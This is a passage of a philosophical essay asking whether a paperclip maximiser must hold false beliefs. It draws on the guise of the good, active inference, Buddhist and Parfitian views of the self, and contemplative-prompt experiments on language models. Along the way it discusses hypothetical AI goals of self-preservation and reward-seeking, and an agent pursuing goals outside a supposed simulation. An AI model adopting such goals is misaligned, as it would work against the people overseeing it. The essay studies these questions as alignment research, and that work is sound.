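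Today's language models fit neither picture well. No programmer wrote down a utility function for them, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they therefore need to understand concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. This weakens Bensinger's point about timing, because developers can now shape a system's goals after it has learned what people mean. But the essay also notes that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

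## Whether wanting something involves believing something about it

In the replies to Loosemore, a maximiser's goal is separate from its beliefs, so correcting the beliefs leaves the goal unchanged. There are two arguments against this. The first is that wanting paperclips involves believing that they are good. The second comes from a theory of the brain in which an agent stores its goal as a prediction, and the prediction is false until the agent has acted. If either argument works, no maximiser could know all the facts, because having the goal would mean having a false belief.

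### Wanting something as good

The evaluative argument has two premises:

1. To pursue something is to take it to be good.
2. Endless paperclips are not good.
3. So the maximiser believes something false.

Philosophers call premise 1 the guise of the good. Tenenbaum's *Guise of the Good* (2013) traces the idea to Plato's early dialogues. The name comes from Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever people will, they will *sub ratione boni*, under the aspect of the good.

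In the best-known modern example, from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man says he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose, but just to have it. His listener will try to find out what he sees in it. Suppose he answers that philosophers have taught him that anything can be an object of desire, and this happens to be his. Anscombe calls that answer "fair nonsense". Later writers added a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios and someone who wants to count blades of grass. The maximiser would say much the same about paperclips as Anscombe's man says about mud. But as Tenenbaum says, such examples don't settle the matter, because an opponent can insist that these desires are merely unusual.

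Raz (2008) argues in *On the Guise of the Good* that people who act intentionally do so because of what they believe about the action, and that those beliefs guide them until they finish. He infers that they approve of the action in some respect, and so see value in it. He compares this to fear, which is partly a matter of thinking that one is in danger. On his view, people needn't have the thought that the action has value in mind, or even use the word "good". For example, a miner who votes to keep a doomed colliery open may insist that his vote will do no good and that he is only following his principles, but Raz still counts him as seeing value in the vote.

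Raz claims only that agents see *some* good in what they do, so his thesis allows for people who knowingly choose the worse option. This weakens the case against the maximiser, because there is some good in a paperclip's holding sheets of paper together. The argument works only if premise 2 means that there is no good at all in making yet another paperclip, which is plausible once no paper is left to clip.

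It is also unclear whether a paperclip maximiser would believe that paperclips are good. Raz allows that an action may sometimes be our main ground for ascribing such a belief, just as we ascribe to anyone who thinks his brother is a bachelor the belief that his brother is unmarried. But he also requires the belief to help explain the action, and the maximiser's probabilities and utilities already fully explain what it does. A defender of the thesis could reply that a machine that only calculates with probabilities and utilities doesn't act intentionally. A review of the essay collection *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good* notes that the thesis is conceptual rather than psychological, and that it may seem more plausible if it covers only rational agents. But if the thesis doesn't cover the maximiser, we can't use it to infer what the maximiser believes.

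### Velleman's and Setiya's objections

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, rejects the thesis for people too. He compares belief to an inventory, which is meant to match what is on the shelves, and desire to a shopping list, which is a guide to what to put there. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Velleman accepts that someone who wants a thing regards it as good, if this means only that they regard it as something to be brought about, but he says this is not yet a judgement of value.

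Velleman compares believing with daydreaming. Someone who daydreams about being rich treats it as true, in a way, that they are rich, but they aren't judging that they are, because they aren't trying to get the facts right. Someone who believes they are rich is trying to, and drops the belief when the evidence goes against it. The question is then whether people regulate their desires to track what is good, as they regulate their beliefs to track what is true. Velleman thinks desires track only what is attainable, since nobody can desire what they take to be impossible or to have happened already, but people do desire what they take to be worthless.

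Velleman deliberately chooses perverse examples. Milton's Satan resolves to pursue evil, and Velleman says that if Satan came to think evil was good, he would just be a well-intentioned fool. A man in despair smashes crockery because doing so is worthless, and he would stop if it seemed likely to do him good. Anscombe thought one could still find something Satan values, such as the freedom of an unsubmissive will. Velleman replies that this makes Satan a lover of liberty rather than of evil.

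The philosopher Kieran Setiya's objection, as Tenenbaum reports it, doesn't depend on such characters. Someone can act because of a fact even though that fact is no reason to think the action good. Since both things can be true of a person, Setiya asks why the person couldn't believe both. Tenenbaum answers that some things can be true together even though nobody can believe them together, as in "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining."

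The maximiser's version would be "I am bending this wire because it will become a paperclip, and that is no reason to think it good." The sentence about rain is absurd because anyone who sincerely says the first half expresses the belief that the second half denies. The maximiser's sentence is absurd in the same way only if acting expresses a belief that the action is good, which is the point in dispute. Setiya also argues that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible, an objection that *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* discusses. This seems right about the saucer of mud, since saying that mud is good wouldn't have helped the man's listener understand why he wanted it.

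Tenenbaum defends a subtler version, in which desiring something means that it appears good to you, not that you believe it is good. A squash player who has just lost may feel an urge to smash his racket into his opponent without believing that this would be good. Tenenbaum compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows that they are the same length. This version avoids many of the counterexamples, but it also removes most of the case for delusion. Someone who still sees the lines as unequal after measuring them is not deluded, and a maximiser could similarly find paperclips attractive while knowing that they are worthless.

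Part of the case still holds, because Tenenbaum also draws on Donald Davidson's account of people who act against their better judgement. Davidson held that they make two judgements, a reflective one about what is best given all the considerations, and an unconditional one that shows in what they do. On this account, a maximiser that acts does judge in favour of paperclips, and that judgement could be false, depending on what "good" means.

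### What "good" would have to mean

The word "good" also causes difficulty for the guise of the good. If it means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, it is plainly untrue that everyone always pursues it. If it means whatever an agent is after, as it did for Thomas Hobbes, the thesis is true but trivial. Defenders look for a meaning in between. Finding a suitable meaning is even harder for the argument against the maximiser, because a single meaning has to make both premises true.

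| Meaning of "good" | Does the maximiser take paperclips to be good? | Are endless paperclips good? |
|---|---|---|
| Good whatever anyone wants, and some things are | Yes, if the guise of the good holds in this sense | Almost certainly not |
| Good whatever anyone wants, but nothing is | Yes, if the guise of the good holds in this sense | No, and neither is anything else |
| Good from the agent's own standpoint | Yes | Yes |
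| Good by human standards | No | No |

The top row is moral realism, the view that facts about value exist independently of what anyone wants or thinks. The argument is strongest on this view, although a false belief is not necessarily a delusion.

The next two rows are forms of anti-realism. If people think of their goals as objectively good but nothing is objectively good, then the maximiser has a false belief, but so does a doctor who wants to cure malaria. The argument would then condemn having any goal, narrow or not. If "good" means good from the agent's own standpoint, as it roughly does for Street, then the maximiser is right to think paperclips are good. In a further kind of anti-realism, calling something good expresses an attitude and doesn't describe anything, so the maximiser has no belief here that could be false.

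With human standards, premise 2 is easy to accept, but premise 1 is no longer believable. The maximiser can want paperclips without thinking that they score well by our standards, and Yudkowsky's point about the two rankings was that it never consults ours. Critics who call the maximiser's goal obviously worthless often seem to switch between the top row and the bottom one.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths

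A realist can also argue from intelligence, without relying on the guise of the good. On this view, a superintelligence would discover moral truths just as it would truths of physics, and knowing them would move it to act on them. If it still wanted only paperclips, it must have missed a moral truth. This argument assumes that there are moral truths, that enough intelligence will find them, and that finding them is motivating.

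The last assumption is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an action to be morally right is motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement motivates only people who also want to do what is right. They point to psychopaths who seem to know right from wrong but don't care. Internalists commonly reply that such people are only reporting what others call right, not making moral judgements. Internalism is a different view from the guise of the good, as Tenenbaum stresses, and neither implies the other. Internalists claim that judging something morally right leads to wanting it, whereas premise 1 is that wanting something involves judging it good in some way, not necessarily morally.

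If externalism is true, a maximiser could know every moral truth without being motivated by any of them. If internalism is true, an unmotivated maximiser hasn't really made the moral judgements, even if it can answer ethics questions correctly. Lacking those beliefs makes it ignorant, but not deluded unless it also clings to a false one, such as that there is nothing wrong with killing people to make wire from their bodies.

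Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could survive if Hume was wrong: the maximiser could have desires that override its moral motivation, lack the relevant moral beliefs, or be too alien to have beliefs at all. Only the first clearly lets it know every moral truth, and it then has a weak second motive, so it is not quite a pure case. In the second it may simply be ignorant, and in the third it has no false beliefs because it has no beliefs. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. That is enough for Bostrom's purpose of predicting what powerful systems might do. But an agent without that faculty would not fully comprehend those moral facts, so this reply defends the thesis without showing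 that a maximiser could know all the facts.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong sets moral realism aside, because nobody can currently settle the dispute over it by observation, and asks which goals an AI could have. He allows for exceptions much like Bostrom's, then lists what someone must believe if they think no efficient real-world agent could have some goal G. They must believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to design such an agent, that no system of rewards could train one, that no evolutionary pressure could produce one, and that even a rich society that badly wanted G would be unable to achieve it. The last claim is hard to believe for paperclips, since a government that paid enough for them would get a great many.

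For superintelligence, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen. Someone connects it to an AI of human ability that wants paperclips. The AI lists its options, asks the oracle how many paperclips each would yield, and takes the best. Together they pursue paperclips with superhuman skill, so anyone who denies this is possible must say that no such oracle could exist. An internalist might answer that an oracle that understood morality would refuse to help, but to predict what people will do, the oracle only needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, not whether they are correct. Like Bostrom's reply, this is a good argument that a maximiser could be extremely capable, but it doesn't settle whether the maximiser would be missing a moral truth.

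David Dalrymple, known as davidad, defends a current version of the realist view. He directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, until 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says some claims about what is good are truer than others. Human cultures have tested their norms against one another for thousands of years, and he thinks those norms converge for the same reason Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians arrived at the same quadratic formula. He believes that there is a dominant strategy for doing well in the universe, that it involves cooperation and pluralism, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would work it out. He calls moral realism the heart of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He understands Yudkowsky to hold that human values are worth passing on because they are ours, but adds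 that the two haven't discussed this.

Dalrymple does not claim that a maximiser is impossible. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a written dialogue from January 2026 between Vals and Dalrymple (as davidad), covers how his views changed. In 2012 he thought that minds would be drawn naturally towards certain values. Then the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and he realised that dangerous strategic skill could develop without any wisdom, which made the paperclip maximiser seem more coherent to him. He still cites AlphaZero, a later program that learned by optimising from scratch, as an example of how to build a cold, amoral optimiser. His optimism is about language models, which absorb human writing before they are trained to pursue goals.

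Even if cooperation is the dominant strategy, as Dalrymple claims, learning this would not by itself correct the maximiser. It would have an excellent reason to cooperate, but only as a means to more paperclips. The quadratic formula is likewise useful to agents with all sorts of goals, and learning it doesn't change what they finally want. Dalrymple tries to close this gap with his metaethics, which holds that what is ethical *is* what the largest coalition of minds across many universes would choose to simulate and embody. Finding that persuasive requires accepting a good deal of speculative metaphysics, and a maximiser could accept all of it and still care only about making paperclips. His evidence that current models are growing wise comes from his own conversations with them, and he says he can't transfer it to anyone else.

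### Goals stored as predictions

Hiveism's claim that agents act to make the world fit their model has a technical counterpart in active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce the error. It can do this through perception, by changing its estimate to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its estimate. Someone who means to pick up a pencil predicts the sensations of a reaching arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. Pezzulo (2023) concludes that the brain learns its models to get around in the world, and not (or not only) to understand it.

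The argument for delusion is then short:

1. An agent with a goal predicts that it will observe the goal achieved.
2. When it begins to act, the evidence counts against the prediction.
3. So it keeps a false belief against the evidence until it succeeds.

A person with a pencil succeeds within a second, which ends the false belief, but a maximiser that can always make one more paperclip would always hold it.

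To write a goal as a prediction, one turns utilities into probabilities:

P\*(*o*) = exp(β*U*(*o*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*o′*)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o′*, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in utility count. P\* is called a prior because the agent has it before it observes anything. Suppose that a full box of paperclips has a utility of 2, an empty box has a utility of 0, and β is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the prior for a full box is 7.39/8.39, or 88%, which leaves 12% for an empty one.

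The agent also has a forecast, Q, of what each action will lead to. It chooses the action whose forecast is closest to the prior, using a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*a*) = Σ Q(*o* | *a*) × ln[Q(*o* | *a*) / P\*(*o*)].

| Action | Forecast for a full box | Forecast for an empty box | Distance from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 80% | 20% | 0.03 |
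| Leave it idle | 10% | 90% | 1.60 |

So it runs the machine. (The full theory also favours actions that reduce uncertainty, which this example leaves out.) The 88% is clearly not what the agent expects to happen. If it were, the agent would think the box would probably be full whatever it did, so it would have no reason to run the machine. Some systems do mix what they want with what they expect, such as sequence models that take their own actions as evidence, but an agent that did so here would be bad at making paperclips.

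The translation from utilities to priors is imperfect. With β at 1, a guaranteed full box is at a distance of 0.13, further from the prior than the 80% forecast, so the agent prefers an 80% chance of a full box to a guaranteed one. Raising β to 10 fixes this by lowering the prior for an empty box to about two in a billion. A more single-minded agent has a prior closer to certainty, and anyone who read that prior as a forecast would think the agent wildly deluded. If there is no limit to the number of paperclips and each adds the same utility, the sum in the formula is infinite, so no such prior exists and the formula can't represent the unlimited maximiser.

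### Wiese's misrepresentations

Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that if active inference is correct, every voluntary movement depends on the brain getting something wrong. The error is about the senses, not the goal. Just before someone reaches for a pencil, sensory signals indicate that the arm is still. If the brain gave these signals their full weight, it would correct its prediction of movement, and the arm would stay where it was. To start the movement, the brain must temporarily underestimate how precise the senses are. Wiese calls this a systematically beneficial misrepresentation.

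His evidence includes an experiment in which people feel a force and try to reproduce it. They press too hard when they use their own finger but not when they use a joystick, which suggests that they feel the effects of their own movements less. People with schizophrenia make this mistake less. Harriet Brown, Friston and colleagues simulated a possible explanation. In their simulation, a brain that doesn't turn down its senses can still move by holding its prediction more confidently, but it then feels less force than it predicted and wrongly infers that something outside is pushing back. They call this false inference a delusion. In this theory, feeling one's own movements too weakly is a small, useful error that protects people from the much worse error of delusion.

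According to one competitor to active inference, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the sensations that will follow, and we feel predictable sensations less. Wiese thinks active inference accounts better for experiments in which people try to tickle themselves, though he says one of the explanations he relies on may need further validation.

The underestimate resembles a delusion because it involves discounting contrary evidence. But it is brief, usually unconscious, and concerns the reliability of the senses. The person reaching for the pencil doesn't believe they are already holding it.

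Wiese also considers whether the prediction of movement is a misrepresentation. One reply is that it works like a desire. His desire for hot tea represents something that isn't the case yet, but it would be strange to call it mistaken for that reason. Friston and his co-authors, however, say that active inference destroys the usual distinction between representations that register the world and those that change it. If so, the prediction is not simply a desire, and Wiese leaves the question open.

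One way to tell whether a prediction is acting as a belief or a desire is to see what should happen when it doesn't match the world. A belief ought to change, whereas a desire can stay the same while the agent changes the world. In the box example, the forecast functions as a belief and the prior as a desire. New evidence about the machine should change the forecast of 80%, but no evidence about the machine bears on the prior of 88%. It therefore makes no sense to call the prior inaccurate, just as it makes no sense to call Velleman's shopping list a bad inventory.

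The case of the arm is harder because a single estimate seems to serve as both belief and desire. But that is a claim about how human bodies begin to move, and other agents may work differently. An agent that compares expected numbers of paperclips keeps its probabilities separate from its utilities. It can correctly predict that the box will stay empty unless it acts, and run the machine for that reason.

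## Whether a fixed goal depends on a false belief in a self

An agent that keeps its probabilities separate from its utilities can want paperclips without being wrong about paperclips. It could still be wrong about itself. Buddhist philosophers have long argued that people cling to what they want because they misunderstand who is doing the wanting, and a few writers on AI apply this to machines. The argument has two premises:

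1. Clinging to a goal rests on taking oneself and the goal to be solid and separate things.
2. Neither of them is.
3. So an agent that knew itself clearly would hold the goal more loosely.

If the argument works, a maximiser that knows all the facts is impossible, because one of the facts would undo its goal.

### Ignorance, craving and emptiness

In this argument, ignorance means the habit of seeing things, and oneself most of all, as more lasting and independent than they are, rather than a lack of information. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to denial in psychoanalysis, in which a mind hides some evidence from itself and so reasons its way to the conclusion it wanted. That is close to a delusion in the sense used here.

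Craving is the demand that things be a certain way for me. Ignorance strengthens it, because someone who believes in a permanent inner self will feel that it needs protecting and satisfying. The ignorant person overlooks emptiness, the fact that nothing has an essence of its own, since everything depends on its parts, its causes and the way people classify it. In an old Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is the wheels, the axle or the pole. It is none of these, nor is it something separate from them. "Chariot" is a convenient name for parts in a certain arrangement, and Nagasena says the same of his own name.

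Emptiness doesn't make ordinary things unreal. The king still arrived in a chariot, and a maximiser could accept that a paperclip is only wire in a shape that people find useful and go on counting paperclips. Buddhist texts also don't treat every wish as craving (*taṇhā* in Pali). *Chanda*, a desire to act, may be wholesome, as when a teacher wants pupils to learn. So the argument needs a reason to think that a fixed goal involves craving.

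In *Recursive Alignment*, Hiveism defines a goal as a conflict between model and world that the agent prefers to settle by changing the world, and concludes that final goals are always at odds with modelling reality accurately. Hiveism also regards the line between self and other as arbitrary, and thinks we experience it only because we have not yet formed a higher level of cooperation, as cells did when they combined into bodies. An AI with some self-awareness might try to preserve itself and resist joining anything larger. One of Hiveism's remedies is for the AI to see through "the illusory nature of self and all goals".

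But a mismatch with the world need not be an error, as with Velleman's shopping list. In the same essay, Hiveism also allows that an agent might refuse to cooperate because its goal conflicts with cooperation and it expects to win, rather than out of ignorance. Such an agent has made no mistake unless that expectation is wrong.

In *Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots* (2012), the sociologist James Hughes draws on Buddhist psychology, in which a sentient mind grows out of a body, feelings, perceptions and cravings. He thinks a machine mind would have to develop in a similar way. It would need the illusion of self to become sentient, and could learn to see through the illusion only afterwards. If he is right, a maximiser that plans well but isn't sentient would not need the illusion. A sentient maximiser would have had it at some stage, but a goal can outlast a false belief that came with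 it, as when someone takes up running because he thinks it will make him taller and keeps running after he learns that it won't.

### Parfit on personal identity

Derek Parfit, who devised the example of the man indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, argued for a similar view of the self without relying on Buddhism, though he remarked in *Reasons and Persons* that Buddha would have agreed. He held that a person's existence consists of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, such as memories, intentions and a continuing character, with no separate soul or inner owner.

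In one of Parfit's cases, a machine records every cell of someone's body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. They can't both be the original person, since they are two people, yet each is as closely connected to the original as a single survivor would have been. Parfit concluded that the question "Will it be me?" may have no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the bodies and the mental connections. He thought the connections are what matters, and they come in degrees.

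Such cases are routine for software. An operator can pause, copy or edit a program, or run a thousand copies at once, so a self-improving AI would have more reason than we do to accept Parfit's view. If the view is true, a maximiser that knows all the facts would know it, but how that knowledge would affect its goal is an open question.

Parfit's concerns did change when he changed his mind about the self. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls then disappeared. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's. But he also considered the claim that nobody has reason to be specially concerned about their own future if there is no further fact of identity beyond physical and psychological connections. He thought one could defensibly accept or reject this claim, since someone might simply care about the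 connections. So even for self-interest, where the argument ought to be strongest, Parfit didn't think the facts compel anyone to give up that special concern.

Other people's experience is less encouraging than his. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger, Rai and Garfield surveyed Hindus, Westerners and three groups of Buddhists. Tibetan monks denied most firmly that the self continues over time, yet they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. A Buddhist teacher might reply that the monks knew the doctrine without having absorbed it. That may be so, but if continued clinging always proves that someone hasn't absorbed the doctrine, no example could count against the argument.

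### Petersen on future selves and other agents

The philosopher Steve Petersen draws a more hopeful conclusion from Parfit's view in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), a reply to Bostrom. Petersen argues that goals that are good for people seem too abstract to program in advance. If a superintelligence has to *learn* its complex final goals, it must in effect reason about what those goals are. Because the goals cover a long stretch of time, it must consider its future selves as well as its present one. But no sharp line divides an agent's future selves from other agents, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly. If it gives weight to what its future selves want, it has no principled reason to ignore what everyone else wants. Its reasoning about its own goals could therefore be ethical reasoning.

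Petersen's conclusion is conditional, and the paperclip maximiser doesn't meet the condition because it already has a simple final goal. It may have to work out what counts as a paperclip, but not what it ultimately wants.

Two things can also differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. And the maximiser doesn't need a sharp line between itself and others. If it helps a later version of itself that will make a million paperclips, it does so because of the paperclips. It has the same reason to help a stranger's factory that would make just as many, and no reason to help a person who will never make any. In this sense it is already impartial between itself and others, as Petersen hopes a superintelligence would be, though its only goal is paperclips. Petersen's argument has more force against an agent that favours its own future only because it is its own.

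### Goals that mention the agent

The scope of the Buddhist argument also depends on this difference. The maximiser's goal does not mention the maximiser. Suppose it can either run its factory until the wire runs out, making 900 more paperclips, or feed its own computer into the furnace and let an ordinary machine turn all the metal into 1,000. If nothing else is at stake, it will choose the furnace. Usually it will protect itself, because a working maximiser makes more paperclips than a broken one. But to protect itself for this reason, it only has to predict what a particular machine will do, which doesn't require believing in an inner owner.

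An agent might instead want *to be the one* that makes as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a machine can either make 1,000 paperclips itself or split into two copies that make 600 each.

| Goal | Stay as one | Split in two |
|---|---|---|
| That there be paperclips | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| That I make paperclips, where both copies count as me | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| That I make paperclips, where only one copy counts as me | 1,000 | 600 |

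The agent with the first goal splits without having to ask which copy it will be. The agent that wants to make the paperclips itself can't decide until it knows what counts as itself, and if Parfit is right, no hidden fact settles that. If it understands the case against such a fact and still insists that one copy will really be it and the other an impostor, it has the kind of belief that the Buddhist argument describes, and its goal depends on that belief. But it could instead adopt a working rule, such as counting every system that runs its code as itself. This would make its vague goal precise without a false belief.

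So the argument applies to some goals about oneself, such as wanting to survive forever in a sense beyond any continuity of memory or code. An AI could well have a goal about itself. For example, a system that learns from rewards might come to want its own reward to be high. The argument does not apply to goals about how much of something the world contains, such as paperclips or happiness.

Claude and Hiveism draw a similar distinction in their essay, between the paperclip maximiser and a "self-maximiser", whose goal is itself. Paperclips are outside the agent, so a paperclip maximiser could recognise when it had reached its goal. A self-maximiser can never reach its goal, because the self it serves consists only of the act of serving it. They suggest that without its belief in a lasting self that could win, the self-maximiser would have only an arbitrary preference left, which they liken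 to a coin toss. They don't show that a *paperclip* maximiser would lose anything it needs if it lost this belief.

The other half of the first premise is that the agent takes its *goal* to be solid. Claude argues from physics that an agent whose goal applies "above all, everywhere" is asserting an absolute frame of reference. Under relativity there is no such frame, so Claude concludes that the maximiser is in effect trying to violate relativity. But Yudkowsky's maximiser adds up the seconds that each paperclip lasts. If it measures those seconds by a clock attached to each paperclip, observers in every frame of reference will agree on the total, and the maximiser can want a large total without claiming that its own standpoint is special. It can also know that its goal is an arbitrary pattern in a computer's memory. The maximiser therefore needn't think its goal is solid, unless "solid"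 means only that the goal in fact persists.

### Whether insight would supply a new motive

Claude and Hiveism think an agent that sees through its self and its goals could respond in one of three ways. It might seal the goal off from further examination, which they expect would limit its intelligence. It might drop the goal and adopt no other, like the arhat, the Buddhist figure who sees through suffering and comes to rest. Or it might hold its goals lightly and act to relieve the suffering of others, like the bodhisattva, who sees the same thing but returns to help. They note that Buddhist traditions have argued for two thousand years over whether awakening must lead to that return.

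The two authors had already agreed that understanding doesn't provide a motive, and here they add another reason. Only compassion gives an agent grounds for turning to compassion, so an agent without it has none, and if the agent is free to turn, it is equally free to refuse. Claude adds that when Hiveism removed every instruction and waited, it drifted into eloquent talk about having seen through things and didn't start to help anyone. This is one conversation, reported by the language model that took part in it, and the argument depends little on it.

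The concession may not go far enough. An agent faces this choice only if the insight has left it with no goal that motivates it. A maximiser that learns its goal is groundless still has its utility function and still acts on it.

Laukkonen and colleagues connect insight to compassion more directly. They hold that seeing through the boundary between self and other logically equates other people's suffering with one's own. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argued that if suffering has no owner, I can't justify preventing mine and ignoring yours. This is a strong challenge to someone who already wants to prevent their own suffering, but it doesn't apply to a maximiser that doesn't suffer or has no concern for its own suffering, because it has no such concern to extend to others.

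Hiveism also argues that goals themselves produce suffering, so freedom from suffering would be better for any agent than reaching its goal. In *Painful Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen treats much human suffering as a kind of error signal. Its main form is frustration, which arises when an agent gets less reward than it expected. Illusions make frustration worse, such as overconfidence in one's own control and the idea of a self that needs defending. But an agent free of illusions would still register losses, because it would still be acting in an uncertain world with limited knowledge and computing power, and it needs the signal to learn. If a maximiser expected 1,000 paperclips and got 700, it would be accurate to record a loss of 300, whatever it believed about the self. If recording the loss hurts, the maximiser will want to stop the pain only to the extent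 that the pain interferes with making paperclips.

### Experiments with contemplative prompts

Laukkonen and colleagues go beyond argument and test Buddhist ideas on language models. They propose to build four principles into AI systems:

- **Mindfulness** is continuous monitoring of one's own thinking, so that a narrow goal can't take over unnoticed.
- **Emptiness** means treating every belief and goal as provisional.
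- **Non-duality** means seeing the boundary between self and other as something the mind constructs.
- **Boundless care** is concern for the suffering of all beings.

They expect emptiness to prevent runaway pursuit of a single objective, such as making paperclips, because the system would never treat any goal as absolute. In their mathematical sketch, which uses active inference, emptiness is a number α that sets how heavily the agent relies on its priors. When the priors encode goals, lowering α weakens those goals. In the earlier paperclip-box example, halving the weight of the 88% prior for a full box reduces it to 73%, and a weight of zero leaves the agent indifferent between a full box and an empty one. The formula gives a way to weaken an agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that strong preferences are mistaken.

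Laukkonen and colleagues twice limit their claims about what insight can do. They say emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to ensure good motives, so they add care as a separate principle. They also say a paperclip maximiser that stayed attentive to the present would be less likely to override human needs, but the objective they give it already includes those needs.

The main experiment used 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful prompts on subjects such as violence, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each request once as written and once with each of six sets of contemplative instructions. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

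| Instructions added to the request | Mean score out of 100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Reflecting on one's prior beliefs, then answering | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The effect size for all four principles together is 0.96, measured as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The gain from emptiness alone was the only one that was not statistically significant, although emptiness is the principle that bears most directly on fixed goals. The exercise in reflecting on prior beliefs, which Laukkonen and colleagues describe as a structured form of emptiness, did better. But its instructions also included thinking about possible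 harms and ethical considerations, which could account for the gain.

The grading also favoured the contemplative answers. Harmfulness made up only 20% of the score, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together made up 40%. Several prompts asked for compassion or admissions of uncertainty, and the grader rewarded both. The experiment had no equally long prompt that asked for care and kindness without Buddhist ideas, so it can't separate the effect of those ideas from the effect of simply asking for kindness.

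Laukkonen and colleagues also report that contemplative prompts raised cooperation and joint rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with an effect size above 7. In each round of this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. An effect size above 7 can come from a moderate change in play, because effect size compares the change with the spread of results, and that spread is tiny if a model plays almost identically each time.

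*Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling* describes an informal replication by Shimo, a software developer, that found much smaller effects. Three models each played 20 rounds against six fixed strategies, with and without the four principles. Cooperation rose from 52.5% to 99.2% for Qwen 2.5, the smallest of the three, from 61.7% to 70.0% for Qwen 3.5, and from 75.0% to 87.5% for GPT-4o mini, with effect sizes of 1.11, 0.18 and 0.32. Shimo ran each condition only once per model. Against an opponent that always defected, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of the 20 rounds with the contemplative prompt and lost by 96 points to 1. Without the prompt, it cooperated in just one round. An agent that saw its situation more clearly would presumably have noticed what its opponent was doing, so the model seems to have been obeying the prompt rather than gaining insight from it.

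Shimo's software repository, *contemplative agent rules*, contains another trial that follows the original game more closely, with ten rounds and opponents that cooperate with a set probability. Each condition was run twice. Against an opponent that always defected, Qwen 3.5 cooperated in 5% of rounds without the prompt and 95% with it. In the earlier version, the prompt had raised its cooperation only from 10% to 20%. The same four principles thus had very different effects on the same model when the format of the game changed.

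Even a large and reliable effect would not show that fixed goals depend on a delusion. The models in these experiments had no fixed final goal. They were following instructions, and the contemplative text gave them new ones. The scores also measure what the models did, not what, if anything, they believed about themselves. A closer test would train a model to pursue one narrow goal, then change only its beliefs about its own identity, without any advice about kindness, and see whether the goal weakened. If it did, that model's goal would depend on a belief about itself, but a maximiser of another design could still learn the same thing about itself and keep its goal.

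## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

A paperclip maximiser could learn that it has no inner self and go on making paperclips, because its goal doesn't mention the self. But a discovery about paperclips could disrupt its goal. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things that exist according to its world-model. Adopting a better world-model can cause an ontological crisis, in which the agent's goal uses terms that the new model doesn't contain.

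Suppose the maximiser's first world-model consists of solid objects, each with a position, a shape and a label. Its utility function counts the objects labelled "paperclip", and there are 1,000 of them. The agent then studies physics and builds a far more accurate model, which contains only fields, which are quantities with a value at every point in space. In this model, a paperclip's steel wire is a region where the fields have certain values. Atoms come off the wire and others settle on it, and physics doesn't fix exactly where the clip begins. The new model contains no objects labelled "paperclip", so the utility function gives every possible future a score of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

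The agent could translate the goal so that a certain pattern in the fields counts as a paperclip. It could keep its picture of solid objects and explain away what it learned from physics, but it would then hold a false belief. Or it could let the goal change and want something else or nothing.

### Keeping the old picture

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that keeps its old picture because its design allows no other. The agent wants as much diamond as possible, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of around 1900. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can form is that a gigantic computer, itself built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics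 and controlling its camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

A maximiser that could consider only solid objects would likewise come to believe that a solid machine was faking its experiments. This belief is false, and the evidence favours a much simpler hypothesis, so it is a delusion by the definition used here. It is an unusual delusion because the agent may reason faultlessly from the hypotheses its designers let it consider, which don't include the true one.

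### De Blanc's translation method

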